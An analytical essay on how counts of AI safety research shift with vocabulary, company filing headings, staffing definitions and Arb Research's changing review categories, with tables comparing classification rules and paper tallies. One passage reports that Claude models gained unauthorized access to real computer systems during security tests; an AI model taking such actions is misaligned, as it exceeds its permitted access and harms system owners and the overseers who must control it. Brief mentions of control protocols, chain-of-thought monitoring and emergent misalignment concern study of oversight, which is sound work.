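Wilfley and colleagues did not adjust their totals for the amount of text OpenAI published each year. If OpenAI published about eleven times as much text in 2024 as in 2022, the extra text would account for the entire rise in the total for "safe".

The ratio between the counts of two words is more reliable than either count alone, because it doesn't depend on how much text OpenAI published. OpenAI used "safe" and its related forms about 1.1 times for every mention of "alignment" in 2022, and about 17 times in 2024.

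The totals fit better with OpenAI adding new kinds of documents, in which "safety" is the usual word, than with OpenAI replacing one word with the other. Mentions of "alignment" fell by 17 while mentions of "safe" rose by 623, so replacing the word in otherwise unchanged text would explain under 3% of the rise. Replacement could explain more if OpenAI would otherwise have used "alignment" far more often in 2024, but we can't tell that from the totals.

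The 2025 count needs a different correction because the data end in July. The 322 mentions of "safe" up to then are less than half the 2024 total. At the same monthly rate, they would reach about 550 by December, a fall of 20%. This estimate assumes that OpenAI publishes at a steady rate throughout the year, so one large release in the autumn could make it wrong.

The "ethics" totals also seem to contain a mistake or a change of unit. They add up to 16 for the whole period, the same as the number of web articles that contain a form of the word. But the researchers report that 11 of those articles contain it once and the other five more than once, which makes at least 21 mentions. Perhaps they counted articles for "ethics" and mentions for the other words, or perhaps the automated count missed some forms, such as "ethicist". The discrepancy hardly affects their conclusion that the word is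 rare. If the five articles had three mentions each, the total would be 26, compared with 1,688 for "safe" and its related forms.

Even with these corrections, the totals would not measure research. Mentions of "alignment" fell from 57 to 37 in 2023, the year OpenAI founded its Superalignment team. Wilfley and colleagues don't say whether they counted "superalignment" as a form of "alignment". If they left it out, OpenAI's new name for the work may have lowered the count.

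Some research never reached the website. In *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, Naomi Bashkansky wrote that when she joined the company's alignment team, she found more safety research than she had expected. Much of it had no outlet because it was too short or informal for the main blog. OpenAI set up the separate blog partly for work that it would not otherwise have published. The blog is outside the two sections of the website that Wilfley and colleagues searched, so repeating their method would miss it. OpenAI also now collects system cards on another site, *Deployment safety*. A new count limited to the original sections could show a decline in safety language simply because some documents had moved.

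### Ethics-washing, or new products and rules

Wilfley and colleagues argue that a leading company's vocabulary matters because laws and standards for AI are still being written. They say talk of safety favors technical and compliance staff, while talk of alignment leaves out social scientists and the communities that AI affects. They have some evidence that OpenAI adapts its language to its readers. A form of the word "ethics" appears in 17.2% of the publications but only 3.8% of the web articles, and two of the three publications that use it most had outside co-authors. The web article that uses it most announces a new compliance chief, whose previous job title at Uber included the word.

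This supports the claim that OpenAI does not organize its public writing around ethics. It does not fit the further charge of ethics-washing well, because a company that hardly uses the word "ethics" gets little reputational benefit from it. The web articles also do not support the claim that OpenAI "increasingly omits" ethical vocabulary, since the word was absent before 2019 and reached its highest total in 2024. The publications support that claim somewhat better, since the three that use the word most date from 2018 to 2020. Showing that OpenAI's language is a cover for its conduct would require evidence about that conduct, which the study does not include. Wilfley and colleagues recommend that future research compare OpenAI's statements with its technical practices.

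A plainer explanation is that OpenAI's vocabulary followed its products and the rules that apply to them. The big rise in "safe" and "risk" came in 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A company with a widely used product has to publish usage rules, test results and answers to regulators. De and colleagues' collection includes a transparency report that OpenAI provided under the European Union's Digital Services Act. In a safety update from the time of GPT-4o, OpenAI listed ten safety practices, including testing before release in line with its voluntary commitments. Only one of the ten was "alignment and safety research". An update like this adds many mentions of "safety" to a website without adding any research.

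The plainer explanation accounts for the timing and the new phrases better than ethics-washing does, but it doesn't imply that the companies merely follow regulation. De and colleagues quote Anthropic asking for rules that are as "surgical" as possible and Google urging governments to be cautious about legal liability. Companies that help shape the rules may also help choose their wording. Besides its practical reasons for using "safety" more, OpenAI could also have had commercial reasons to prefer it as a reassuring word.

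Sorting the 424 articles by type would help separate these possibilities. If OpenAI's research posts kept roughly the same vocabulary from 2022 to 2024, the change came mainly from the growing number of product and policy documents. If the research posts also moved from "alignment" to "safety", the five checks would help show whether the work had changed too.

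## Character, welfare and model behaviour work at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI changed the tag on an article without changing the article. Since 2024, Anthropic has used the heading "Alignment" on its website for posts on subjects as different as the personality of its AI model Claude, whether Claude might have experiences that matter morally, and a new feature of its chat product. Someone else could reasonably file these posts under character, welfare and product. OpenAI does similar work on ChatGPT's personality and advertises most of it under headings about building products.

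Much of this work is persona-framed, meaning researchers treat a model's behavior as that of a character with traits they can train or measure. Whether persona-framed work has grown depends heavily on whether one counts it by the publisher's category, the method or the purpose.

### Claude's constitution and character

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* under "Announcements" on 9 May 2023. The post explains Constitutional AI, a training method in two phases. In the first, the model criticizes and revises its own responses using a written list of principles. In the second, an AI system, instead of a human judge, picks the more harmless of several responses, using one principle at a time. Anthropic said it aimed to make a model's values explicit and easy to adjust. It presented the result as a success for scalable oversight, and an endnote describes the work as an extension of reinforcement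 learning from human feedback. The post does not discuss character as a subject of research.

Thirteen months later, Anthropic published *Claude’s Character* (2024) under "Alignment". It announced that Claude 3 was the first model to receive "character training". Researchers wrote a list of traits, such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Claude then generated messages a user might send about a subject related to a trait, wrote several responses to each, and ranked the responses by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic used the rankings to train a preference model, which scores responses, and then used this model to teach Claude the traits.

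Anthropic argued that giving a model good traits is "in many ways a core goal of alignment", because traits determine how it reacts to new and difficult situations. It expected readers to see character as "a product feature" instead. It also acknowledged that many people found Claude 3 more engaging, and that character training might be part of the reason. The project therefore had an alignment purpose and probably a commercial benefit. Researchers could correctly classify it as alignment work by its purpose or as product work by its effect.

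In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long explanatory document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) opens with a preface headed "Our vision for Claude's character". Anthropic says its use of the document grew out of techniques from 2023 but has "evolved significantly". Claude now uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including example conversations and rankings of possible responses.

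The new constitution is hard to put in a single category. It covers helpfulness to customers, following company guidelines, ethics, accepting human oversight, and Claude's nature and wellbeing, which correspond fairly well to product, policy, character, alignment and welfare. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic treats security, safeguards and policy as separate areas and defines alignment partly as making sure that its models "consistently behave in line with our Constitution". By that definition, all work that brings Claude's character closer to the document is alignment work. Anthropic can also change what counts as alignment by editing the constitution, which would affect any yearly count that uses this definition.

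Several 2026 publications made the persona framing more explicit. Anthropic proposed a "persona selection model" to explain why AI assistants seem human. The theory, which draws on ideas that many others had discussed, holds that modern training produces human-like behavior by default. According to the blog gu-log (2026), which was discussing the theory by 25 February, it starts from the idea that a model learns to play every kind of character during its initial training.

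Other persona-framed work appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog. "Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character", listed there in March, describes a method that searches for categories of user questions that reliably make a model violate its intended character. In another post, Anthropic found that training Claude on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably improved its alignment, even though these texts looked nothing like the tests used to measure alignment.

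### Welfare as alignment, product and policy

Anthropic also placed model welfare work within alignment. Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher* reported that Kyle Fish, the company's first full-time employee working on AI welfare, joined its alignment science team in mid-September 2024. His hiring would add one alignment researcher to a headcount by team but none to a headcount by subject, which would instead count him as the first welfare researcher.

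Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* (2025) announced a research program on 24 April 2025. Fish leads the program, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches AI welfare research program* (2025). It studies when, if ever, the welfare of AI systems deserves moral consideration, how much a model's preferences and signs of distress matter, and what cheap precautions a company could take. Anthropic wrote that the program overlaps with its work on alignment science, safeguards, Claude's character and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and also opens "entirely new" directions. The company still filed the announcement under "Alignment" in October 2026.

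One of the low-effort precautions became a product feature in August 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) explains that Claude can close a conversation in the consumer chat product as a last resort when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests. The user can then start a new one. In tests before release, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred not to do harmful tasks, showed a pattern of apparent distress with users who sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations.

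Anthropic said it developed the feature "primarily" as part of its exploratory work on AI welfare, but that it also has "broader relevance to model alignment and safeguards". The work therefore counts as a product if classified by what Anthropic built, as welfare if classified by its main purpose, and as alignment if classified by where it appears on the website. Anyone who allows only one category per item has to discard the other two.

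In *Anthropic has bigger problems than Claude's feelings*, Olson reported that sustained cruelty toward Claude would violate Anthropic's usage policy from November 2026. She objects that concern for the chatbot's wellbeing diverts attention from matters such as cybersecurity and proper limits on AI. Anthropic, by contrast, holds that welfare and safety partly overlap, since Claude's psychological security may affect its judgment and safety. That claim is unproven, but if it is right, some welfare work is also safety work, and a table that puts each piece of work in only one category would undercount one of them.

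### OpenAI's Model Behavior team

In August 2025 OpenAI was hiring for a team called Model Behavior and listed the jobs under "Research". Its *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* posting describes the team as a small group of "expert tastemakers, designers, PMs, and researchers" responsible for how the company's models behave. Its *Software Engineer, Model Behavior* posting adds that the team views "the model as the product itself". A year earlier, Anthropic had denied that this description applied to its own character work.

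By August 2026, OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist* posting for "Personality and Model Behavior" came under a different heading, "Post-training", which is the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. The team, part of a larger one called Personal AGI, studies subjects such as emotional intelligence and tries to create models that feel tailored to each user.

Interesting Engineering's job board advertised a "Personality & Model behavior" team in May 2025, three months before the Model Behavior advertisements, so the Model Behavior team may not simply have moved into post-training and added a word to its name. The May description is also closer to the 2026 one, since both describe research on how to "shape personalities and guide the behavior of models" used by hundreds of millions of people. One team may have used two names, or two teams may have merged.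 The similar wording doesn't show which happened, because OpenAI reuses its advertising text, as the alignment postings showed. The advertisements do show that the heading is new, but post-training is a kind of research, so the heading could have changed without anyone's work changing.

By late 2026, at least three OpenAI teams did this kind of work. Besides Personality and Model Behavior, a Model Experience team shapes "the default character and behavior of ChatGPT", according to OpenAI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* posting. The third team works on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. OpenAI's *Agent Post-Training, Personality* is listed under "Agents" and says that personality includes whether an agent handles disagreement honestly and takes initiative at the right moments. A search of team names for "model behavior" would find only one of the three.

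Anthropic also trained Claude in 2024 to express disagreement and not just tell people what they want to hear. Anthropic treats this trait as part of alignment, while OpenAI assigns it to a product team. The purposes differ somewhat. OpenAI wants its agent researchers to study which behaviors create trust, satisfaction and "continued use", while Anthropic warned that an excessive desire to be engaging would be a bad trait for a model. But a classifier given only descriptions of the methods would receive much the same input from both companies, since both work with training data, reward models and tests of behavior.

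OpenAI also classes some of this work as policy. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* is a job listing that includes finding where a model's behavior "drifts from the intended safety posture". Andrea Vallone led the company's model policy research until she left and joined Anthropic in January 2026. The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming emotionally attached to its chatbot. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) instead lists her among senior staff who left over a shift of resources toward ChatGPT. A tally of departures would count hers as a policy departure, even though Anthropic addressed emotional attachment in 2024 through character training, by giving Claude a trait that discourages people from seeing more in the relationship than there is.

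Staff also changed. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* named Joanne Jang, the model behavior lead, among those who had left OpenAI by July 2026. Her departure is a reason not to assume that the teams of late 2026 continued the work of 2025 unchanged.

### Eleven documents under three rules

Classifying eleven of these documents under three rules shows how much the choice of rule affects which ones count as persona-framed. Under a category rule, a document counts if the publisher's heading refers to character, persona or personality. Under a method rule, it counts if the work trains or measures a model's traits. Under an aim rule, it counts if the stated purpose is to shape, test or explain a model's character. The documents are a hand-picked sample, and three are job advertisements, so the results illustrate the rules but don't measure either company's research.

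| Document | Date | Filed under | Main stated purpose | Method | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first constitution | May 2023 | Announcements | Make values explicit | No | No |
| Anthropic, character training | June 2024 | Alignment | Give Claude good traits | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, welfare program | April 2025 | Alignment | Study possible model welfare | No | No |
| Anthropic, ending conversations | August 2025 | Alignment | Reduce risks to model welfare | Yes | No |
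| OpenAI, Model Behavior job | August 2025 | Research | Make models better for people | No | No |
| Askell and colleagues, new constitution | January 2026 | Company | Describe Claude's intended character | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, persona selection | February 2026 | Research | Explain why assistants seem human | No | Yes |
| Anthropic, character red-teaming | March 2026 | Alignment Science Blog | Find failures of character | Yes | Yes |
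| Anthropic, training on the constitution | 2026 | Alignment Science Blog | Improve alignment | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, Personality and Model Behavior job | August 2026 | Post-training | Shape and personalize models | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, agent personality job | September 2026 | Agents | Make agents good collaborators | Yes | No |

The category rule needs no column, because the answer is always no. These are the resulting shares, with the share filed as alignment added for comparison:

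| Share of documents | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona-framed, by category | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 6 |
| Persona-framed, by method | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Persona-framed, by aim | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Filed as alignment | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 6 (33%) |

Between 2025 and 2026, the share of persona-framed work rises from a third to five sixths when the documents are classified by method, and from zero to two thirds when they are classified by aim. The classification by category has no persona-framed work. The share filed as alignment halves over the same period. These eleven documents could therefore be described as a boom in character research, a retreat from alignment, or neither.

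The category rule gives a count of zero because neither company has a heading for this work. The automatic classifiers behind the large paper counts also have no persona category, although a yearly review of the field has created a category for character training.

Some of the individual decisions are also debatable. The 2023 constitution gets a "no" for method because most of its principles are for judging a single response. But two of its 58 principles are about which response a person of good character would give, one of them describing a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person", and others favor responses that show humility or less selfishness. Counting that as a "yes" would change the 2023 method share from 0% to 100%, and the share would then fall after 2023 instead of rising. The choice of sample also matters, since replacing OpenAI's August 2025 advertisement with the one from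 May would raise the 2025 method share from one in three to two in three.

A larger sample would not bring the rules into agreement, because they ask different questions.

### An old method or a new program

So is character research a new name for the preference training and constitution work of 2023, or did Anthropic start something new?

The best evidence for continuity is that Anthropic called the 2024 method a "character" variant of Constitutional AI. In both versions, people write a text, the model produces several responses, and an AI system, instead of human raters, compares the responses with the text to create a training signal. The main change was that the text used traits instead of principles, and even this had a precedent in the two principles about people of good character. There is also some continuity of staff, since Amanda Askell, a lead author of the 2026 constitution, was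 first author of a 2021 paper that the 2023 post names as a forerunner.

The content of the training is better evidence for a new program, because Anthropic reversed some of it. In 2023 Anthropic used principles that favored responses less likely to imply that the model had feelings, preferences or a lasting identity. One principle was to choose the response "least intended to build a relationship with the user". A year later, the list of traits included wanting "a warm relationship" with people and a reminder that Claude can't develop deep or lasting feelings for them. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had trained earlier models to deny being sentient or to avoid the question. It trained Claude 3 to treat the question as open. The 2026 constitution goes further and expresses concern for Claude's sense of self.

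The form of the text changed too. Anthropic reported in 2023 that much longer and more specific principles tended to make the training generalize less well. In 2026 it reported that explaining why some actions are better than others, or describing Claude's character more richly, could work better than demonstrations of good behavior alone. The two findings are compatible because long rules differ from long explanations, but they suggest that by 2026 Anthropic was running experiments on a question it had not been asking in 2023.

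*Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification*, an online essay, offers another argument that character training was new in substance. Some commentators had wondered why Claude 3 Opus seemed more deeply aligned than Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, although Anthropic trained all three on largely the same constitution. The essay answers that Claude 3 had also received character training. This could explain a difference from Claude 2, but it is less convincing for Claude 3 Sonnet, because Anthropic described adding character training to the Claude 3 generation generally, which includes Sonnet. Something else must explain at least part of the difference between the two Claude 3 models.

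How much of this work was new, rather than relabeled, seems to vary from one piece to another. Character training extended an existing method to new content. Calling it a relabeling would ignore the reversals, but a count that shows "character research" starting from zero in June 2024 would exaggerate how new it was. The welfare program has the strongest claim to be new, because it had its own question, a new hire, and tests of preferences and distress that had no equivalent in the 2023 post. The persona selection model is a new explanation that Anthropic built partly from other people's ideas.

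There is no direct evidence that Anthropic insisted on the word "alignment" in 2024 to gain credit for making a more likable product. The timing is consistent with that motive, since the company already knew that users found Claude 3 engaging. But the traits included truthfulness and a willingness to disagree, which plausibly matter for safety.

### Engineers who moved from product to security

Staff counts depend on definitions in the same way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) described changes the company had made after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. It also reported that the company had earlier moved about 150 product engineers. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that they went to the security, reliability and privacy teams.

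Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) put Anthropic's workforce at roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025, so a group of 150 people would be large, at about 6.5% of the company. The true share was probably smaller, because the company was growing quickly.

Safety staff did not necessarily grow by 150, because many people would not call keeping a product running reliably or protecting customers' data AI safety. Press accounts also differ on whether the move was permanent. Axios' wording suggests a transfer, while ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* called it a secondment and eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reported that the company had "temporarily redirected" the engineers.

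Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic had 200 alignment researchers and another 100 people in security, reliability and privacy before the move.

| Who counts as safety staff | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 200 | 200 | 0% |
| Alignment, security, reliability and privacy, permanent posts only | 300 | 300 | 0% |
| The same teams, averaged over a year in which the engineers spend six months there | 300 | 375 | +25% |
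| The same teams, everyone working there on the day | 300 | 450 | +50% |

Fortune (2026) reported that the move started in April, four months before Anthropic's post. An analyst who dated the increase from the post would place it just after 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed the first of the incidents, and might well conclude that the incidents had caused it. eSecurity Planet describes the move as part of an earlier companywide push on security.

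Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, later reported that Anthropic had already shifted dozens of technical employees to projects on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now shifting more than 100 others. The dozens came mainly from the teams that train and run its models, so they were probably not the product engineers seconded in April. Unlike the April move, this one would raise even a count limited to alignment staff, though only by the number who went to alignment projects. Adding the 150 engineers from April to this second group gives more than 250 people, but that total is right only if privacy and reliability count as safety and the April engineers had not yet returned to their products.

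## A yearly review of the field and its changing categories

Arb Research's yearly list of AI safety research added a heading for character research in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such heading. Arb has published three editions of the list: *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (November 2023), *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (December 2024) and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (December 2025). There was no sign of a 2026 edition by early October 2026. The reviewers call their work shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the subjects and spend only an hour or two on each entry.

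One of the review's original purposes was to track name changes. In 2023 the reviewers wrote that the field had no common knowledge of which lines of research people had abandoned and which they had renamed. They have since replaced "Alignment & safety" in the review's own title with "technical AI safety", so someone who searched titles for reviews of alignment would find only the first edition.

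### How the reviewers find and sort research

The unit of the review is the research agenda. *Methodology*, a page accompanying the 2025 edition, describes an agenda as an abstraction spanning several papers and organizations. Work can be grouped into an agenda because it has similar methods, similar aims or a common leader. Anthropic's work on circuits, the small computations inside a model, is a very coherent agenda. "Iterative alignment", nudging a model toward better behavior by optimizing its outputs, is an enormous one with no leader.

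A paper can appear under several agendas, so adding up the entries would count some papers more than once. In the 2024 edition, the reviewers warned that grouping work by agenda excludes exploratory research, or "anything which doesn't have a manifesto". A group could therefore enter the list by publishing a statement of its aims, without changing its work.

The review covers technical work on the safety of AGI and leaves out misuse, policy, AI rights and anything close to a product, such as standards. This excludes Anthropic's model welfare program, even though Anthropic files it under "Alignment". The 2024 edition noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, had become a policy organization. The reviewers moved MIRI's work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what an agent is, to their "graveyard" of inactive agendas,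 but added that some of the researchers were still working on alignment elsewhere. The next year's review listed agent foundations as an active agenda, without MIRI's name.

The reviewers have searched more widely each time. In 2023 they included whatever the lead reviewer had heard of, if at least one person had recently worked on it. He did not look for the "notable amount" of research by academics and ordinary laboratories that don't describe their work as alignment. In 2024 the team searched machine learning conferences and arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. The team also collected every post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, and reviewed the top 100.

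For the 2025 edition, the reviewers collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, along with all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They included "steerability" because some academics use it as a rival term. They also added posts from the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, several people's lists of links, and a year of Twitter posts. Searching for "alignment" also brought in papers on sequence indexing, an unrelated use of the word, which the reviewers had to remove.

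A search like this still depends partly on labels, so it could miss a safety paper that uses none of the three terms, unless one of the other sources included it.

The 2025 search produced more than 3,000 links. A language model discarded those that looked irrelevant and suggested an agenda for each of the rest. Because the model's omissions were systematic, the reviewers told it to discard links cautiously, then went through the remaining links and reclassified them by hand. They also tried having AI revise the taxonomy to fit the papers, but the results "weren't very good". The team used its own judgment to set the final categories, dividing about 70 agendas among its members, who split or merged many of them as they worked.

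### Why the links rose faster than the field

*Methodology* gives the number of links in each edition.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links listed (approximate) | 200 | 300 | 800 |
| Rise from the previous edition | – | 50% | 167% |
| Links expected from 20% growth since the previous edition | – | 240 | 360 |

The reviewers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year, and they explain the rise in links by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown." Growth of 20% would have raised the number of links from 300 in 2024 to 360 in 2025. The 2025 edition has 800, so growth at this rate would account for only 12% of the increase.

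The two rates measure different things. The number of links depends on how much research exists, how much of it the reviewers find, and how much they choose to include. The 20% is supposed to describe the field alone, but the reviewers don't say how they estimated it or whether they mean people, papers or money. If they mean people, the links could have risen faster because each person published more. But output per person would have had to more than double in a year to explain the whole gap, which seems unlikely.

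The numbers are rough, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. *Methodology* elsewhere gives a count of about 700 links from the original scrape that made it into the review, which would still be a rise of 133%. If the field itself had grown by 50%, that growth would explain 150 of the 500 extra links.

The same figures can be used to estimate roughly how much the earlier editions missed. If the 20% is right, a search as thorough as the one in 2025 would have found about 667 links in 2024 (800 divided by 1.2). The 2024 edition listed 300, or 45% of that. In the formula from the first section, r, the share of relevant research that the counter detects, would have more than doubled between the two editions. The reviewers are open about this change in coverage, but quoting 300 and 800 without their explanation makes it look like rapid growth in the field.

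### New top-level categories

In 2023 and 2024 the two largest technical categories were "Understand existing models" and "Control the thing". The 2025 edition replaced this division with "black-box" safety, which works mainly with a model's behavior, and "white-box" safety, which examines or changes what happens inside it.

The old categories grouped research by purpose and the new ones group it by method, so the two sets don't correspond exactly. For example, the 2023 edition listed activation engineering, which steers a model by changing its internal activity while it runs, under both understanding and control. The 2024 edition listed it under control, and the 2025 edition moved it to white-box safety, which the reviewers equate with interpretability. Its 15 listed outputs in 2025 add about 8% to the white-box total. Under the 2024 edition's boundaries, they would have counted as control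 research.

The word "control" also has two meanings in the review. As a top-level category, it covered any attempt to influence a model's behavior predictably. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, uses it more narrowly for precautions that would still work if a model were trying to defeat them. The 2024 edition estimated that about nine people worked on the narrow agenda, while the broad category included more than 1,000 people working on iterative alignment. The 2025 edition keeps only the narrow meaning as a heading. A reader who compared "control" in the two editions would therefore see a steep decline, even if Redwood's kind of research had grown.

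The reviewers made other changes that would interrupt a trend series. They moved model evaluations from a subsection to the top level because there were so many. They sorted agendas less by who leads them and more by type of solution. They also stopped collecting public funding figures, so a series of those would end in 2024.

### Six agendas in three editions

The table follows six agendas from the 2025 edition back to 2023. Some copies of the earlier editions have lost their headings, so the 2023 entries are based on the outline in the Alignment Forum's copy of *shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, and the 2024 entries are based partly on matching the descriptions.

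| Agenda in 2025 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 category | What changed | Similar work under an earlier heading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character training and persona steering | Absent | Absent | Black-box, model psychology | New category | Partly |
| Model specs and constitutions | Absent | Absent | Black-box, model psychology | Split from iterative alignment | Yes |
| Iterative alignment | "Prosaic alignment", under control | "Iterative alignment", under control | Black-box | Renamed, then moved and divided | Yes |
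| Chain of thought monitoring | "Externalised reasoning oversight", under control | No public outputs; a related agenda under control | Black-box | Renamed and broadened | Partly |
| Guaranteed-Safe AI | Two agendas, under theory | One agenda, under control | Safety by construction | Merged and moved twice | Yes |
| Brainlike-AGI safety | "Social-instinct AGI", under control | Left out, then restored | Safety by construction | Renamed and moved | Yes |

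Brainlike-AGI safety is the clearest case of relabeling. Its goal is to work out how human social instincts arise in the brain and use the answer in designing AI. The agenda's description opens with the same sentence in all three editions. In 2023 and 2024 the agenda had one named researcher, Steve Byrnes, and one funder, the Astera Institute. The reviewers initially left it out of the 2024 edition and restored it when Byrnes mentioned the omission in a comment. Someone who counted agendas on the day of publication would have wrongly recorded that it had disappeared.

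Guaranteed-Safe AI aims to make AI systems prove that their actions meet a precise safety specification. In 2023 the reviewers listed two versions, led by different people, and said they hoped the two would merge. They then merged the entries. The estimated staff rose from about six people to between 10 and 50, while the money seemed to fall from roughly £50 million to something over $10 million. But the heading had changed from "Resources" to "Publicly-announced funding", and the 2024 entry covered more researchers, so these figures don't imply that more people were sharing less money.

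The reviewers renamed "prosaic alignment" to "iterative alignment" because they thought a name should be one that the people it describes would accept, and the old one was not. The work under the two names was much the same. The estimated staff was about 1,000 in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024, and more than 500 "in some sense" in 2025. All three numbers are loose guesses, and two are only lower limits, so they are not evidence that half of these researchers had left.

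By 2025 the reviewers had also moved some work out of iterative alignment and into a new section, "model specs and constitutions". They describe this work as writing down values and rules for a model and then training it to follow them. Its methods include Constitutional AI, which they had listed under prosaic alignment in 2023, and deliberative alignment, whose paper they had listed under iterative alignment in 2024.

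Chain of thought monitoring partly continues a 2023 Anthropic agenda, which proposed to make models think out loud and to supervise their reasoning. This is close to the 2025 description. The 2024 edition moved the agenda to a list of those with no public outputs that year and gave one researcher's related proposal its own entry. The 2025 edition lists 17 outputs for chain of thought monitoring. Much of this increase is probably real, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 and researchers then had far more written reasoning to monitor. But someone who followed only the original name would conclude that work on the idea ended in 2024.

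### Where character training came from

The character category is harder to judge. In *Character training and persona steering*, the reviewers define it as mapping, shaping and controlling the personas of language models, so that new models are honest and empathetic and not, for instance, sycophantic. They reason that post-training, prompting and activation engineering may all act on some structured "persona space". Earlier editions put post-training under iterative alignment and activation engineering under edits to a model's internals. The new category groups these methods together because they are used to change a model's persona.

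The first paper listed there, "Open Character Training", uses Constitutional AI, a method that had already appeared in the review. Its first author, Sharan Maiya, was listed in the 2024 edition in a group of three or four people developing ways to detect dishonesty from a model's internals. Maiya, at least, seems to have taken up a new subject rather than relabeled the same work.

A trend series based on the review would show character research rising from zero outputs in 2024 to 13 in 2025. The zero is wrong, because Anthropic announced its character training in June 2024 and the 2024 edition has no entry for it. The 13 are nearly all new papers, since the 2025 edition covers the year to November 2025. But we can't tell from the review how many such papers the reviewers would have found in 2024 if they had looked for them. They also searched much more thoroughly in 2025, so the two numbers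 would not be comparable even if both editions had a character category.

### The case for changing the categories

The reviewers have good reasons to redraw their taxonomy. In 2023 the lead reviewer wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field, apart from a few very vague ones. More recently, researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. The 2025 edition has a category for this effect with 17 outputs, which would have been scattered across other categories or filed as miscellaneous under the 2024 taxonomy. In 2024 the reviewers noticed that much of the best work was in their "miscellaneous" category, and took this as a sign that the taxonomy might be wrong.

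The reviewers also don't present the review as a time series. They want to orient new researchers and give everyone else a reference, and an up-to-date list is more useful for that than one that keeps the same categories every year. *Methodology* calls the taxonomy "specific to this year" and says it will need to be adapted. When someone objected that such a long list would mislead people into thinking there had been a lot of progress, the reviewers didn't agree that they should stop, but they warned in the 2024 edition that "activity is not the same as progress".

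Noting where each entry came from would therefore be a better remedy than keeping the categories fixed. The reviewers did this for some agendas in the 2023 graveyard. For example, they described debate between AI systems as "now called Critiques and ERO", where ERO apparently stands for externalized reasoning oversight. That note was incomplete, because the same edition listed current papers on debate under other headings. In 2025 "Debate" was back as a live agenda, with six outputs.

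## Counts of safety papers that disagree

Arb's reviewers checked their links by hand, but larger counts of AI safety research cover tens of thousands of papers or more, so classifiers do most of the sorting. Safety made up about 2% of AI research in one count and 8.3% of the papers at leading conferences in 2026 in another. The counts cover different years and use different definitions, which explains most of the gap.

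### The main counts

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, the first of two editions of its estimate, reports about 30,000 safety articles for 2017 to 2022, growth of 315% and a share of 2%. The ETO figures in the first section come from the second edition, which covers a period one year later and reports almost the same growth and the same share.

A tracker posted on LessWrong in 2026 covers every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. It is the source of the first section's figure of nine safety papers in 2019. The share of papers about safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

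In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) searched ten conferences, three of them devoted to ethics and society, to learn whether AI safety research addresses racism against Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers they found named a Black community. Their search also produced a yearly share of safety papers, which rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted papers from twelve conferences into safety and ethics to measure how often researchers in the two fields work together. An earlier count by ETO's parent organization, Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), relied less on vocabulary. It started from groups of papers that cite one another and looked for groups with a lot of safety research.

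| Count | Meaning of "safety" | Papers searched | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, first edition | Broad, includes bias | English-language AI articles, 2017–2022 | Classifier trained on staff judgments | About 30,000 papers (2%) |
| ETO, second edition | Broad, includes bias | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | Classifier trained on staff judgments | About 45,000 papers (2%) |
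| Conference tracker | Narrow | 55,794 papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Language model with written definitions | 2,328 papers; 0.3% rising to 8.3% |
| Silva and Oduro | Narrow | 69,290 papers at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Language model with written definitions, in two stages | 2,182 papers; 0.5% rising to 6.4% |
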